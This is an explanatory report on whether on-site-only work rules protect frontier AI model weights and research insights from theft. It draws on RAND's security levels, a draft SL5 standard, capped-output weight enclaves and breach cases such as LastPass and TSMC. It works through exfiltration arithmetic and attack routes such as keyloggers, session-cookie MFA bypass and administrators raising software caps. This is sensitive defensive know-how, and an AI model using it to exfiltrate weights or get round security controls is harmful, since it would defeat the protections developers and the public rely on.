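# On-Site Work, Remote Access and the Theft of AI Secrets

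## What an on-site-only rule changes, and for whom

An on-site-only rule requires staff to do certain work only on premises their employer controls. At companies that build frontier artificial intelligence (AI) models, the most capable of their day, the rule concerns people who handle the companies' most valuable property. Some security frameworks include ending remote work for these people, on the reasoning that supervised rooms and controlled devices make theft harder and that an employer cannot inspect a home network. Theft of this kind is hard to undo. In its study of how to protect AI models, the US research organisation RAND (2024) counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

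### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. RAND cited estimated training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent for a model to process a thousand tokens (fragments of words). A thief would also need the model's architecture, its structure before training begins, but might be able to work that out from the weights. The thief could then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring.

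Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that improve AI systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), counts new network designs, methods of refining a model after its main training, and ways to make a finished model run faster or more cheaply as insights. It excludes weights, raw data and public knowledge. Insights are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads, so securing any single file would not protect them all.

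Staff reach either kind of property through an endpoint, meaning the laptop, phone or workstation they use to connect to the employer's systems. Remote access means connecting from a place the employer does not control, such as a home. A secure facility is a hardened room or building with controlled entry and no personal devices. The US government's version for intelligence material is the sensitive compartmented information facility, or SCIF.

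### Four working arrangements

Employers can let staff work from a laptop on a train, require them to work in a sealed room, or choose something in between. Four arrangements, from loosest to strictest, cover most of the range.

The loosest arrangement lets staff work from anywhere on a managed laptop, which the employer owns and configures. Security then depends on what the systems check at each connection. Google Cloud, describing Google's own infrastructure, uses the term "zero trust" for a model in which no device or user is trusted automatically, whether inside or outside the network. For people who work with weights, RAND paired remote connection with an encrypted tunnel (a virtual private network, or VPN), a physical security key and a fresh login after a gap as short as 60 seconds. It also ruled out personal use of work devices and connection over unprotected Wi-Fi. The weights stay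 on servers and never reach the laptop.

The next arrangement allows work only from approved offices. In the form that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, staff must be in one of a small set of fixed offices to access systems that hold insights, and each office must meet requirements for physical security, connectivity and monitoring. This does not allow work from hotels or shared desks in coworking spaces, even where a VPN would work, but a researcher may still work far from the rest of the team.

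In an ordinary office, staff do the sensitive work in the employer's building, beside their colleagues. The building may have guards, cameras and badge readers, but people still carry phones, their computers connect to the internet, and nobody looks in their bags when they leave. The order of strictness here is based only on where people work, so a small approved office with good monitoring could well be safer than a relaxed headquarters.

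The strictest arrangement is the isolated secure facility, a controlled room with an air gap, meaning no connection to outside networks. RAND described a version in which engineers may run any code they like on the weights, because the machines have no network link or working external ports and guards keep electronic devices from entering or leaving. This relies on the assumption that people can carry out only a little information in memory or on paper. RAND warned that it may become harder to be sure nobody has brought in hidden electronics. For insights, the strictest benchmark of Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also limits staff conversation to approved areas and possibly includes living quarters on the site.

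"On site" usually means at the office, and the weights are usually somewhere else. Joe Kava, then Google's top data-centre executive, said in 2016 that less than 1 percent of the company's employees ever set foot in one of its data centres (Data Center Knowledge, 2016). *One percent of Googlers get to visit a data center* (Wong, 2020) gives a similar figure. Wong, who worked with developers at Google, wrote that the data centres were crucial to their work but that most of the developers had never been inside one. Both accounts are old and come from Google, which employs many people who would have no reason to visit a data centre. Still, the separation between office and weights should hold more widely, since a developer that rents computing power keeps its weights in another company's building.

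A researcher at an office desk reaches the weights over a network, much as a researcher at home does. Coming to the office changes the room, the device and the first stretch of the network. Only an isolated facility changes the rest of the connection, by moving the work inside a closed network.

An on-site-only rule has its full effect on outsiders only when the network enforces it too. An attendance policy governs where staff work, so if the servers still accept connections from outside, an attacker with a stolen login can connect even when every employee is in the office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues close this gap in their strictest benchmark by stating that staff may not use a VPN or any other remote tool to get round the rule.

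### Three adversaries

Location matters in different ways to three adversaries.

An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it. Some insiders act alone, out of grievance or belief. Outside parties recruit others or send them to apply for jobs. RAND pointed out that a recruiter need not reveal an employer or a purpose. A recruiter may tell an employee who thinks the company is too secretive that the goal is transparency. An insider's login works under all four arrangements, so changing where the insider works affects only who might notice the misuse and what the insider can carry away. Someone in an office might see an employee photograph a screen, which nobody would see at home, but the office also gives the insider access to other people's screens, whiteboards and conversations. That extra exposure is probably minor for weights, but it could cancel some of the benefit of supervision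 for insights, which can leak in a few overheard sentences.

In an account takeover, an outsider uses an employee's stolen credentials or compromised computer, so the session looks to the server like the employee's own. An on-site-only rule can help a great deal if the network enforces it, because someone in another country then cannot use a password stolen through a phishing email. The rule helps much less against malicious software on an office computer, which lets the outsider operate from inside the building. RAND noted that measures against insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who masquerade as insiders. For example, cutting the number of people with access leaves fewer employees to corrupt and fewer accounts to steal.

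An impostor gets a job under a false identity and then has valid credentials like any other insider. Impostors need separate treatment because they must first get through hiring under that identity, which is harder in person. Someone who must appear every day, with a face that matches the documents, runs a risk that someone seen only on video calls does not. But requiring physical presence does little to expose a planted agent who applies under a real name. RAND's examples of planted candidates include the British intelligence officer Kim Philby and Marcus Klingberg, deputy head of an Israeli biological research institute, who both held senior posts in the institutions they betrayed.

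### RAND's attacker classes and security levels

To decide how much protection is enough, a company needs some measure of who might attack. RAND sorted attackers into five classes by the resources behind a single operation and matched each class to a security level, SL1 to SL5. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues kept the classes and applied the levels to insights as well as weights. They call the levels for weights WSL and those for insights ISL, and a company may aim for a different level for each.

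| Class | Typical attacker | People and time | Budget, up to | What the matching level should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyist hackers | One person, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely thwarts amateur attempts |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely thwarts most such attempts |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months | $1 million | SL3: likely thwarts syndicates or insiders |
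| 4 | Leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, one year | $10 million | SL4: likely thwarts most of their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, on their top priorities | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | SL5: could plausibly claim to thwart most such operations |

Each level includes the ones below it, so a company at SL3 also meets SL1 and SL2. The wording weakens at the top of the scale, and RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. The scale rests on expert judgement because nobody has counts of attempted and successful thefts to calibrate it. RAND interviewed 32 experts for the weights report, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on 20 for theirs. RAND's experts disagreed much more about what the two state-backed classes of attacker could do than about the three weaker classes, and the case for a secure facility is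 strongest against the state-backed ones.

RAND puts insiders in the third class, beside criminal syndicates, because robust defences against the two take comparable investment, though the specific measures only partly overlap. An insider has far less money and skill than a syndicate but may be a senior member of the research team. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

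The budgets are a poor guide to what an insider can do, because access takes the place of money. An insider who works for a foreign intelligence service combines third-class access with fourth-class or fifth-class support, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues discuss planted operatives under the fourth level. Account takeover is not limited to one class, and the experts they consulted rated exposed credentials and social engineering (tricking staff into giving access) as feasible even for the amateurs of the first class.

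### The comparison that matters

The case for an on-site-only rule depends on how the yearly likelihood of theft through one person with access to the weights or to a set of insights differs across the four arrangements. The comparison assumes that other controls stay the same, including staff vetting, logging of staff actions and limits on what each person may copy.

The question is about one person because the number of people with access also has a large effect on risk. Suppose each of N people has an independent yearly chance p of being the route for a theft. The chance of at least one theft is then 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to N × p when p is small. With an invented p of one in a thousand, the yearly chance is about 9.5 percent for 100 people and 4.9 percent for 50. RAND's SL3 benchmark allows up to 100 people flexible access to the weights through an interface that limits output,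 but only 50 people direct access on an isolated network. A company that moved from 100 people on the interface to 50 in the room would cut its risk nearly in half through headcount, even if the room itself had no effect. Anyone comparing the risk before and after would attribute the whole fall to the room. (In practice, the people in the room could also do more with the weights, which would raise the risk.)

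The figure p is roughly the sum of the chances of theft by each of the three adversaries, and an on-site-only rule reduces some of these chances more than others. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for every 10,000 people with access we expect six thefts a year through account takeover, three by insiders and one by an impostor. A rule that stopped two thirds of the takeovers and every impostor, but no insiders, would cut the total from ten to five. If takeovers accounted for three thefts and insiders for six, the same rule would cut the total only to seven. Much of the disagreement over on-site work is about which mixture is closer to the truth, and whether supervision deters insiders at all.

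In practice, on-site and remote work are hard to compare with other controls held equal, because stricter arrangements combine several controls. A secure facility usually has exit checks, a phone ban and an air gap as well as a fixed location. But some of the strongest controls do not depend on location. A server that limits how much data anyone can retrieve applies the same limit to a researcher at home and one in the office.

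A per-person comparison also leaves out thefts that don't involve an employee. RAND listed 38 ways to attack model weights in nine categories, including exploiting flaws in server software and compromising suppliers. It warned that extra investment against one category does not make up for gaps in another. Moving staff into an office does not fix a flaw in an internet-facing server.

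## Why weights and research ideas need different protection

The weights of a leading model are so large that stealing them takes a fast connection or a storage device, while many research insights are short enough to remember. This difference in size largely determines which controls are effective for each and how much it matters where staff work.

### How long a theft takes

Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, reportedly has 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up a model's weights. At one byte each, they fill 1.05 terabytes, or 8.4 trillion bits. Copying them would take at least 2.3 hours or so at 1 gigabit per second, which a good office or home fibre line can reach, and about 97 days at 1 megabit per second.

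A thief with no usable connection could photograph the numbers on a screen. If each photograph captures 2,500 bytes, roughly a full screen of text, copying the whole file would take 420 million photographs, or more than 13 years at one per second. Video would be faster. If software showed a new screen thirty times a second, a camera could record the whole file in about 162 days, but the thief would have to run that software on a machine that can read the weights.

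Transfer times shrink if the thief settles for less than the whole file. In an interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the first-named author on RAND's weights report, pointed out that models still work reasonably well when they keep only four bits out of every 16. That would halve a file that stores each weight in one byte. He also said that most frontier models combine several sub-models, called experts, and that one expert out of eight might be enough for some uses. Both reductions together would bring 1.05 terabytes down to about 66 gigabytes. The second is probably optimistic, because these models usually switch between experts many times within a single answer, so a usable eighth would be hard to separate from the rest.

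Research insights can be far smaller than model weights. Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group working on security against the most capable states. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) warned that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code. At the other extreme, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a custom training pipeline that takes tens of thousands of lines to implement. The sizes in the table are based on an assumed 50,000 lines of 50 bytes each for the pipeline and one full screen of text for the short technique.

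| What the thief takes | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 100 bits per second | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the weights, one byte each | 1.05 terabytes | 2.3 hours | 97 days | 2,700 years | 420 million |
| One eighth of the weights, at four bits each | 66 gigabytes | 9 minutes | 6 days | 170 years | 26 million |
| A large training pipeline | 2.5 megabytes | Under a second | 20 seconds | 2.3 days | 1,000 |
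| A short training technique | 2,500 bytes | Under a second | Under a second | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 1 |

The slowest speed, 100 bits per second, is a limit Nevo suggested for staff who want to run their own code on the weights. At that speed, the full file would take millennia to copy out, while the short technique would take a little over three minutes. Any limit loose enough for people to work under will allow an insight of that size to leak.

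### Central storage and few readers

A slow connection protects weights only if attackers can't reach a copy outside it. RAND's SL2 benchmark therefore requires a company to keep weights only on servers with built-in access control and encryption, not on local devices such as laptops. Staff may not copy the weights into ordinary files on an ordinary file system. The company must also either block stray copies or search its network for them regularly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say the server-only rule eliminates whole categories of attack on endpoints. Someone who steals a researcher's laptop gets at most a login, which the company can cancel.

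Companies were slow to adopt central storage. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris in 2024 that AI companies had not yet fully centralised their weights, and Thiergart said in May 2025 that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' laptops. Both expected or saw a move towards central storage, so practice may well have improved since. Storing weights on a server also doesn't protect them if the server is publicly accessible. RAND cites a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, about 36 times the size of the file in the example.

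Central storage lets a company control who can read the weights. To show how risk grows with the number of people who have access, Nevo described a chief executive who is 98 percent confident in each of 50 employees. If all 50 can read the full weights, the chance that none of them leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. With ten readers it is about 82 percent. The 98 percent is a guess with no time period attached, but the example shows why Nevo objected to the hundreds of people who, he said, had access even at the companies that took security most seriously. Some experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless companies cut the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

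Much of the disagreement goes away if most staff can use the weights without being able to read them. Nevo described two ways to do this over a network. Security staff can approve a fixed set of programs, such as one that only sends questions to the model and returns the answers. Or researchers can run any code on a secure server that limits how much data it sends back. The limit has to cover every kind of output, because a researcher's code could disguise weights as something else. Nevo argued that a limit of 100 bits per second need not be crippling, since people cannot take in information much faster than that. A researcher who wants a chart could receive the data points and draw the chart on a laptop.

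RAND's interviewees argued heatedly over such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful with little disruption to legitimate work, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely harmful to it. The arithmetic supports the view that limits are effective, at least for weights, but it doesn't show how much they would disrupt legitimate work.

Extracting the weights file through a capped interface takes 2,700 years, whether the person works from home or in the office. For staff with that kind of access, an on-site-only rule therefore adds little protection for weights beyond what the server already provides.

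### The weight enclave

The most developed version of this idea is in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a version 0.1 draft from Thiergart's task force, dated March 2026. It sets out requirements that a company aiming to reach SL5 would need to plan for years ahead. It requires all work on the most sensitive models to take place on an air-gapped network, which may span several sites joined by encrypted links. Inside that network are weight enclaves, small zones that contain the weights and only the systems that must use them directly, such as those for training or answering queries.

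Each enclave occupies a single building. It runs only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it. Researchers and AI models that run experiments have more freedom in the wider network, where they work. They send approved code and requests into the enclave, and results come back through a connection with a fixed maximum speed.

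Hardware enforces that maximum. Thiergart and colleagues intend it to hold even when an attacker has got past every other defence unnoticed. It works because, as Nevo also described, nobody can recover ten trillion bits of information from a billion bits of output. Encrypting or disguising the file does not help the thief, because it still has to fit through the same connection.

The draft leaves each company to set its own cap based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The cap is the size of the file divided by the minimum time a theft should take. For the 1.05-terabyte file to take at least two years to steal, the cap would be about 133 kilobits per second. If a token takes up four bytes, that allows roughly 3,000 words of text per second for the entire company. Protecting the 66-gigabyte slice for the same time would lower the cap to about 200 words per second. Either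 cap would be enough for people reading answers, but the lower one would constrain a company that runs thousands of AI agents at once.

Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume that the model is much larger than the output that has to leave the enclave, and say that a company for which this is false needs other controls. They suggest keeping output small by, for example, removing a model's intermediate reasoning before the answer leaves, or sending out a brief experiment plan for a weaker model outside to carry out.

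The assumption probably wouldn't hold for a large public service. Nevo estimated in 2024 that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, produced at least 100 billion bits of output a day. At that rate, a service would take 84 days to send out as many bits as the example file contains, so a cap that delayed theft for years would also block much of the service's normal output. Thiergart listed as an open question whether companies could keep answering queries at all under SL5. The cap suits a model that a company keeps for internal research much better than one it sells to millions of people.

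The cap also restricts training across several sites, because the computers exchange large volumes of data. Under the draft, enclaves at different sites may not connect directly, and any transfer above the cap must use encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make such training infeasible.

The draft's most important feature for remote work is that researchers and weights can be in different places. It allows remote offices on the wider network, such as one in San Francisco. These offices are hardened facilities, very different from a home, but they need not be near the data centre. Thiergart had said in her 2025 talk that persuading leading engineers to move to data centres in the desert would be extremely hard.

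### Where location still matters for weights

Capping a network cable's data rate does not stop someone who can physically reach the machines. Good portable drives can write about 1 gigabyte per second, fast enough to copy the example file in under 18 minutes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list removing storage devices and planting small portable devices as separate ways to steal. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about a $180 USB cable with a hidden device that lets an attacker control a computer wirelessly, but he did not know of any reported attack that used one.

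A remote user cannot do any of this. A company that moved its researchers into the building that houses the weights to prevent theft would give more people a chance to try. The usual on-site rule avoids this problem because the office is not in that building. The enclave design reduces it by keeping data encrypted until it is inside the AI chip and by protecting the chip against tampering. But the design creates an official reason to carry drives full of weights out of the building whenever a transfer is too big for the capped connection. Encrypting those drives protects the weights only as well as the company protects the keys.

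Remote access is most dangerous when administrators have it. A researcher behind a capped interface cannot change the cap, but an administrator with rights over the weight store may be able to raise it if it is only a software setting. The administrator could also copy the weights to a less protected server or give a new account permission to read them. At 1 gigabit per second, copying the example file would take an evening. Logs would record the changes, but the copying could finish before anyone read the logs.

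An attacker who takes over the administrator's account, perhaps through a compromised home computer, has the same powers. The restrictions on ordinary researchers would not apply, and the logs would point to the administrator. RAND's SL2 benchmark addresses part of this danger by treating code and configuration files that affect security as sensitive in the same way as the weights, but it allows staff to work on both remotely.

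Thiergart and colleagues close most of this gap with two measures. Hardware enforces the cap on outgoing data, so a remote administrator cannot lift it. Sensitive operations on the weights also need approval from two people, at least one of whom belongs to the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Two corrupt or compromised administrators might still get malicious code approved, but its output could leave only at the capped speed unless someone also reached the hardware.

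Probably few companies had hardware limits on output when Thiergart gave her talk. She estimated informally that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and RAND's benchmarks first include these limits at SL4. Where administrators work matters a great deal at a company with only software limits. There, an on-site-only rule for a few dozen administrators, enforced by the network, would probably protect the weights better than the same rule for hundreds of researchers who can only use an interface.

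### Why insights cannot be locked away in the same place

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend keeping insights in central repositories as far as possible, but they judge complete isolation extremely difficult, "possibly even infeasible". Even if a company moves its code and documents to a server, its researchers still take what they know home with them. Many insights are also useful only if engineers across the company apply them, so the company would lose their benefit if only a few dozen people could read them.

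Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to defend, so a company cannot rely on its most valuable ideas being the hardest to steal. Their example is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The mechanism is compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Weights and insights also differ in their value to a thief. Stolen weights can be used at once, but they are only one model, while a better training method can improve every later model the thief builds. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. But an insight can lose its value within weeks if rivals discover it independently, and using it takes computing power, data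 and engineers. A well-equipped state or company therefore gains most from insights, while a small criminal group would probably prefer the weights. Because weights can reveal some of the techniques behind them, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat protecting the weights as the starting point for protecting insights.

Where people work matters more for protecting research ideas than for protecting weights, because a spy can steal an idea just by seeing or hearing it. A spy who sees a new training method on a screen may need nothing more, while one who glimpses a password still has to get into the server and copy the weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added six methods of attack to RAND's earlier list, including shoulder surfing (reading someone's screen from nearby), surveillance from inside or outside the building, and drawing secrets out of staff in conversation.

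In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues base their building requirements on the US government's rules for SCIFs. Which of those rules apply depends on whether a company wants to stop only the theft of weights and encryption keys or also other threats, including the theft of insights. The full rules require walls that block sound and ban windows in most cases. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found the experts they consulted divided over such measures. Some with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical measures were necessary or worth the cost, while most of those from the intelligence community considered them essential against states.

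Working on site changes who can see and overhear a researcher's work. At home it may be a partner or flatmate, in a coworking space it is strangers, and in an open-plan office it is colleagues from other teams. An employer can vet the colleagues, which makes the office safer against outsiders. But the office also exposes insights to any colleague who might steal them, so the employer needs to separate teams inside the office as well as control who enters it.

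Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rely on compartments to protect research ideas. A company divides its research into areas and gives each person access only to those their work requires. At ISL2 this is an informal habit. By ISL4 the areas are encrypted separately, and at ISL5 nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive areas. Compartments limit what any one person can give away, whether that person works at home or in the office. They also hinder research, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. Thiergart thought that the extreme form common in US government programmes would reduce the industry's productivity too much.

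An on-site-only rule also does not stop employees from sharing what they know outside the office. Experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that casual conversations, conference talks and social events were among the main ways employees accidentally leak insights. A researcher who works only in the office can still describe a new technique to a friend at dinner or take it to a new employer.

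## Routes to theft that run through homes and remote hiring

Someone who works from home may use a neglected computer or router, keep a work laptop where there are no guards, and read from a screen that no colleague can see. A company that also hires remotely may never have met the person. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that distributed work introduces distinctive weaknesses, such as shoulder surfing, the theft of equipment or drives, and tampering with devices kept away from the employer's premises. AI research can take place in homes, coworking spaces and conference venues, where physical security is weaker than in a controlled building. Their finding rests on experts' ratings of which attacks are feasible, so it can't show how often thieves use these routes.

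Three controls make theft through these routes harder while letting employees keep working remotely. A managed laptop can block unapproved software, encrypt its disk and report its condition to the company. A physical security key, which RAND paired with remote access, works only with the genuine website, so a fake login page collects nothing an attacker can reuse. A view-only remote desktop keeps the work on a company server and sends only pictures of the screen to the employee's machine. An on-site-only rule should be judged only by the additional thefts it would prevent with these controls in place.

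### Home computers and routers

In 2022 an attacker used an engineer's home computer to get into LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, and copied its backups. *Security Incident Update and Recommended Actions*, by the company's chief executive (Toubba, 2023), explains that the attacker had first compromised a different engineer's corporate laptop and copied 14 of the company's 200 code repositories, along with internal documents and some system secrets. LastPass declared that incident closed, and only later learned that the attacker had used the stolen information to pick targets for a second attack.

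LastPass said in an update, quoted by Computer Weekly, that the controls on its own data centre had led the attacker to target one of the four engineers who held decryption keys for its cloud storage. The attacker exploited a flaw in third-party media software on that engineer's home computer, installed a keylogger (a program that records typing) and captured the engineer's master password.

ITPro's *LastPass hit with ICO fine after 2022 data breach* summarises the next steps, as found by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. The engineer's personal and business vaults shared one master password. The attacker bypassed multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, with a trusted-device cookie, a small file that marks a device as already checked. The business vault contained a decryption key and an access key for Amazon Web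 Services, the cloud provider. Together with information taken the day before, these were enough to extract the backup database. The ICO fined LastPass's UK arm £1,228,283 (*Penalty Notice*, 2025).

An attendance policy alone would not have stopped this theft. The same master password opened both vaults, so the engineer could have worked in the office every day and still typed it at home in the evening. An on-site-only rule would probably have worked if LastPass's systems had also blocked connections from outside the office. It would have been cheap, since it would have needed to cover only four people.

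Other controls might have stopped the theft without a change of workplace. If only a managed laptop could open the business vault, the attacker would have needed to compromise that laptop too, and it would have been unlikely to run home media software. The cookie let the attacker skip the second authentication factor, so a hardware key would have helped only if the system had required it at every access. RAND recommended requiring a fresh login after a gap as short as 60 seconds, which would leave such a cookie little time to be useful. A view-only remote desktop would have helped less, since a keylogger on the home computer records whatever the engineer types into the remote session.

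The case matters for model weights because the attacker did not have to move the stolen data through a home internet connection. A cloud access key works from any computer unless its owner restricts it, so an attacker who has one can copy files from cloud storage straight to another server. A cap on a weight enclave's output would not limit copying from a backup of the weights kept in such storage. Only four people held the keys, far fewer than the 50 whom RAND's SL3 benchmark allows direct access to weights. Giving fewer people access leaves an attacker with fewer targets but makes each one worth more effort.

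According to My TechDecisions, LastPass responded to the breach by helping the engineer secure the home network and personal devices, replacing the most powerful credentials the attacker might know, and turning on a stricter form of multi-factor authentication. The advice the ICO (2025) gave when it announced the fine assumes that home working will continue. The ICO urged organisations that find a risk to restrict access to specific groups of users, and pointed them to its security checklist for working from home.

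A compromised home router is probably less dangerous than a compromised computer. An attacker who controls the router can see which services the household uses, redirect some traffic and attack other devices on the network, but cannot read what passes through a properly configured encrypted tunnel. Sending all of a managed laptop's traffic through a VPN therefore removes most of the risk.

Companies do not always route all of a remote worker's internet traffic through their own connection. Morrison Foerster's *ICO Fines Organisation £4.4 Million Following Phishing Email Attack* (2022) describes an attack on Interserve, a British construction company, that affected the personal data of around 113,000 employees. An employee working from home opened a phishing email, which installed malicious software and gave the attacker access to the workstation. The employee was using split tunnelling, in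 which only some traffic goes through the company's connection and the rest goes straight to the internet. In an office, all of the traffic would have passed through whatever filters the company ran, and forcing it all through the company's connection would have had the same effect at home.

Wireless attacks are harder to attribute to working from home, because the attacker only has to be within radio range, and a car parked outside is close enough to a house or an ordinary office. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention a flaw discovered in 2017 in a common Wi-Fi chip, which let an attacker run code on billions of phones and other devices without logging in. Their benchmark for ISL4 deals with this by banning wireless internet from the secure facilities where staff work on insights. Moving staff into an office with Wi-Fi would give much less protection.

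### Stolen logins and office staff

Attackers can steal passwords from people who never work at home. An office worker can type a password into a fake login page, reuse it on another website or read it out to a caller who claims to be from the IT department. If the company's servers accept connections from outside, that password works as well as one stolen from a remote worker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that attacks using exposed credentials and social engineering succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side, and neither weakness depends on working from home. Issuing company equipment does not guarantee security either, since the LastPass theft began with a corporate laptop.

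Closing the network to outside connections protects office staff as much as former remote workers, but exceptions quickly weaken that protection. A company may bring its researchers into the office but leave a VPN open for executives, travelling staff and engineers on call. An attacker then needs only one account that works from outside, and on-call engineers may have some of the most powerful accounts.

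Hardware login keys already defeat fake login pages, so closing the network mostly helps against two other kinds of attack. Malicious software can steal a session after the employee has logged in, as with the cookie in the LastPass case, and a caller can persuade the help desk to register a new key. A closed network makes both much less useful to someone in another country.

A company can apply this restriction to its most sensitive systems and leave the rest open. *Federal Mobile Workplace Security* (2024), a guide for US government agencies from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives an example in which staff with government equipment may use email, calendars and the financial system from home, but may open intellectual property and personnel records only in the office. The guide also tells agencies to plan as if remote work locations contain hostile threats. An AI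 developer could similarly close the systems that administer the weight store to outside connections while letting researchers read email at home.

### Lost and tampered devices

A laptop taken out of the building can be stolen, but if its disk is encrypted and the weights are stored only on servers, the company loses little beyond the hardware in an ordinary theft. Tampering with a laptop that its owner keeps using is a greater worry. Someone who has a few minutes alone with it can add hidden hardware that records typing or transmits the screen, and the owner may notice nothing. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention break-ins at employees' homes, access to devices left in hotel rooms, and countries that examine travellers' devices at airports under the guise of security inspections.

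Disk encryption protects stored files, but a tampered laptop can capture what the employee types and sees after unlocking it. A view-only remote desktop has the same weakness because its contents still appear on the compromised machine. A hardware key carried separately from the laptop stops an attacker from logging in elsewhere with a recorded password, but does not hide the screen. The ISL3 benchmark therefore calls for periodic inspections of the most sensitive devices, which can include taking them apart to look for hidden radios, storage or keyloggers. If a laptop stays on site, the company can inspect it more often and compare it with identical machines.

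Attackers can also tamper with a remote employee's laptop during delivery. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite 2015 reporting which alleged that a unit of the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment in transit, installed malicious software and sent it on. Offices also receive equipment by post, but if a parcel is addressed to a named researcher at home, an interceptor can tell whose computer is inside. Employers can avoid this by handing over the laptop in person, and the employee can then take it home.

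The device risk depends on where laptops go, and an on-site-only rule may not control that. If a company ends home working but sends researchers to conferences with their usual laptops, those laptops are still exposed in hotel rooms and airports. Requiring sensitive devices to stay in the building, and providing spare laptops for travel, would address the risk directly.

Employees can also move files from a work device to their own storage. The CISA guide describes a defence contract employee who connected an unapproved external hard drive to a work laptop. Searches found more than 3,100 electronic files and more than 110 paper documents, and over 570 of the documents were marked as containing classified information. A laptop that blocks external drives would have prevented the copying to that drive wherever the employee was working, but it would not have stopped the employee from taking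 paper documents.

### Screens that nobody watches

A managed laptop can block screenshots, printing and copying into other programs, and a remote desktop can keep the underlying files on the server, but neither stops someone from photographing the screen with a phone. A hardware key doesn't help either, because the person taking the photograph has logged in legitimately. The server can still limit the damage by recording which documents each person opens and flagging unusual amounts of reading, and a watermark with the reader's name can show who took a photograph that later surfaces.

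A camera is of little use for stealing weights, since the example file would take 420 million photographs. The large training pipeline in the earlier example would take 1,000, or about 83 minutes at one photograph every five seconds. Someone alone at home could do that in an evening, but in a shared office a colleague sitting nearby would have a good chance of noticing. The short technique takes only one photograph, which could pass for checking a message. An on-site-only rule without a phone ban therefore gives some protection to large bodies of code and very little to the compact ideas that may be worth more.

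TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker whose customers include Nvidia and Apple, lost secrets through photographs in a case that came to light in 2025. According to the Taipei Times (2026), Chen Li-ming, a former TSMC engineer, had joined the marketing division of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which supplied TSMC with equipment. Between the second half of 2023 and the first half of 2025, Chen repeatedly asked two engineers still at TSMC, Wu and Ko, for confidential information, including trade secrets about the etching equipment used to make advanced 2-nanometre chips. The material was photographed and reproduced so that Tokyo Electron could evaluate and improve its machines.

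TSMC detected irregularities, investigated and filed a complaint on 8 July 2025, according to an earlier Taipei Times (2026) report. In April 2026 a Taiwanese court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison. Taiwan News reported that Wu received three years, Ko two and another TSMC engineer six, and that the Tokyo Electron unit received a suspended fine of NT$150 million. The judge said Chen was believed to have used relationships with former colleagues to collect the secrets, according to Courthouse News.

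The case supports an on-site-only rule only if the engineers took the photographs outside TSMC's premises. If they took them at a desk inside the plant, they were already on site, and TSMC needed better control of phones. Either way, Wu and Ko had legitimate access and were willing to help a former colleague. The clearest lesson for an AI developer is probably that a former employee who knows whom to ask can reach staff wherever they work.

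Offices expose screens too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment in which security testers tried to collect sensitive information by looking around offices at 46 companies in eight countries. They succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and 49 percent of attempts took under 15 minutes. The experiment is old and did not involve rooms built for secret work, but it suggests that ordinary offices protect sensitive information poorly. At home, few people get near the screen, but outsiders may be able to see in through a window. In a US case from 1980, drug enforcement agents used a telescope to read the labels on containers in an apartment across the street.

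### Workers under false identities

Remote hiring lets a person in another country take a job under someone else's name. North Korea has used this on a large scale, mainly to earn money. Its workers apply with stolen identities and, once hired, have the company send a laptop to an address in the United States. A paid helper there keeps the laptop running in a "laptop farm", a home or other building full of such machines. The worker controls the laptop from abroad, but the connection appears to the employer to come from the helper's address.

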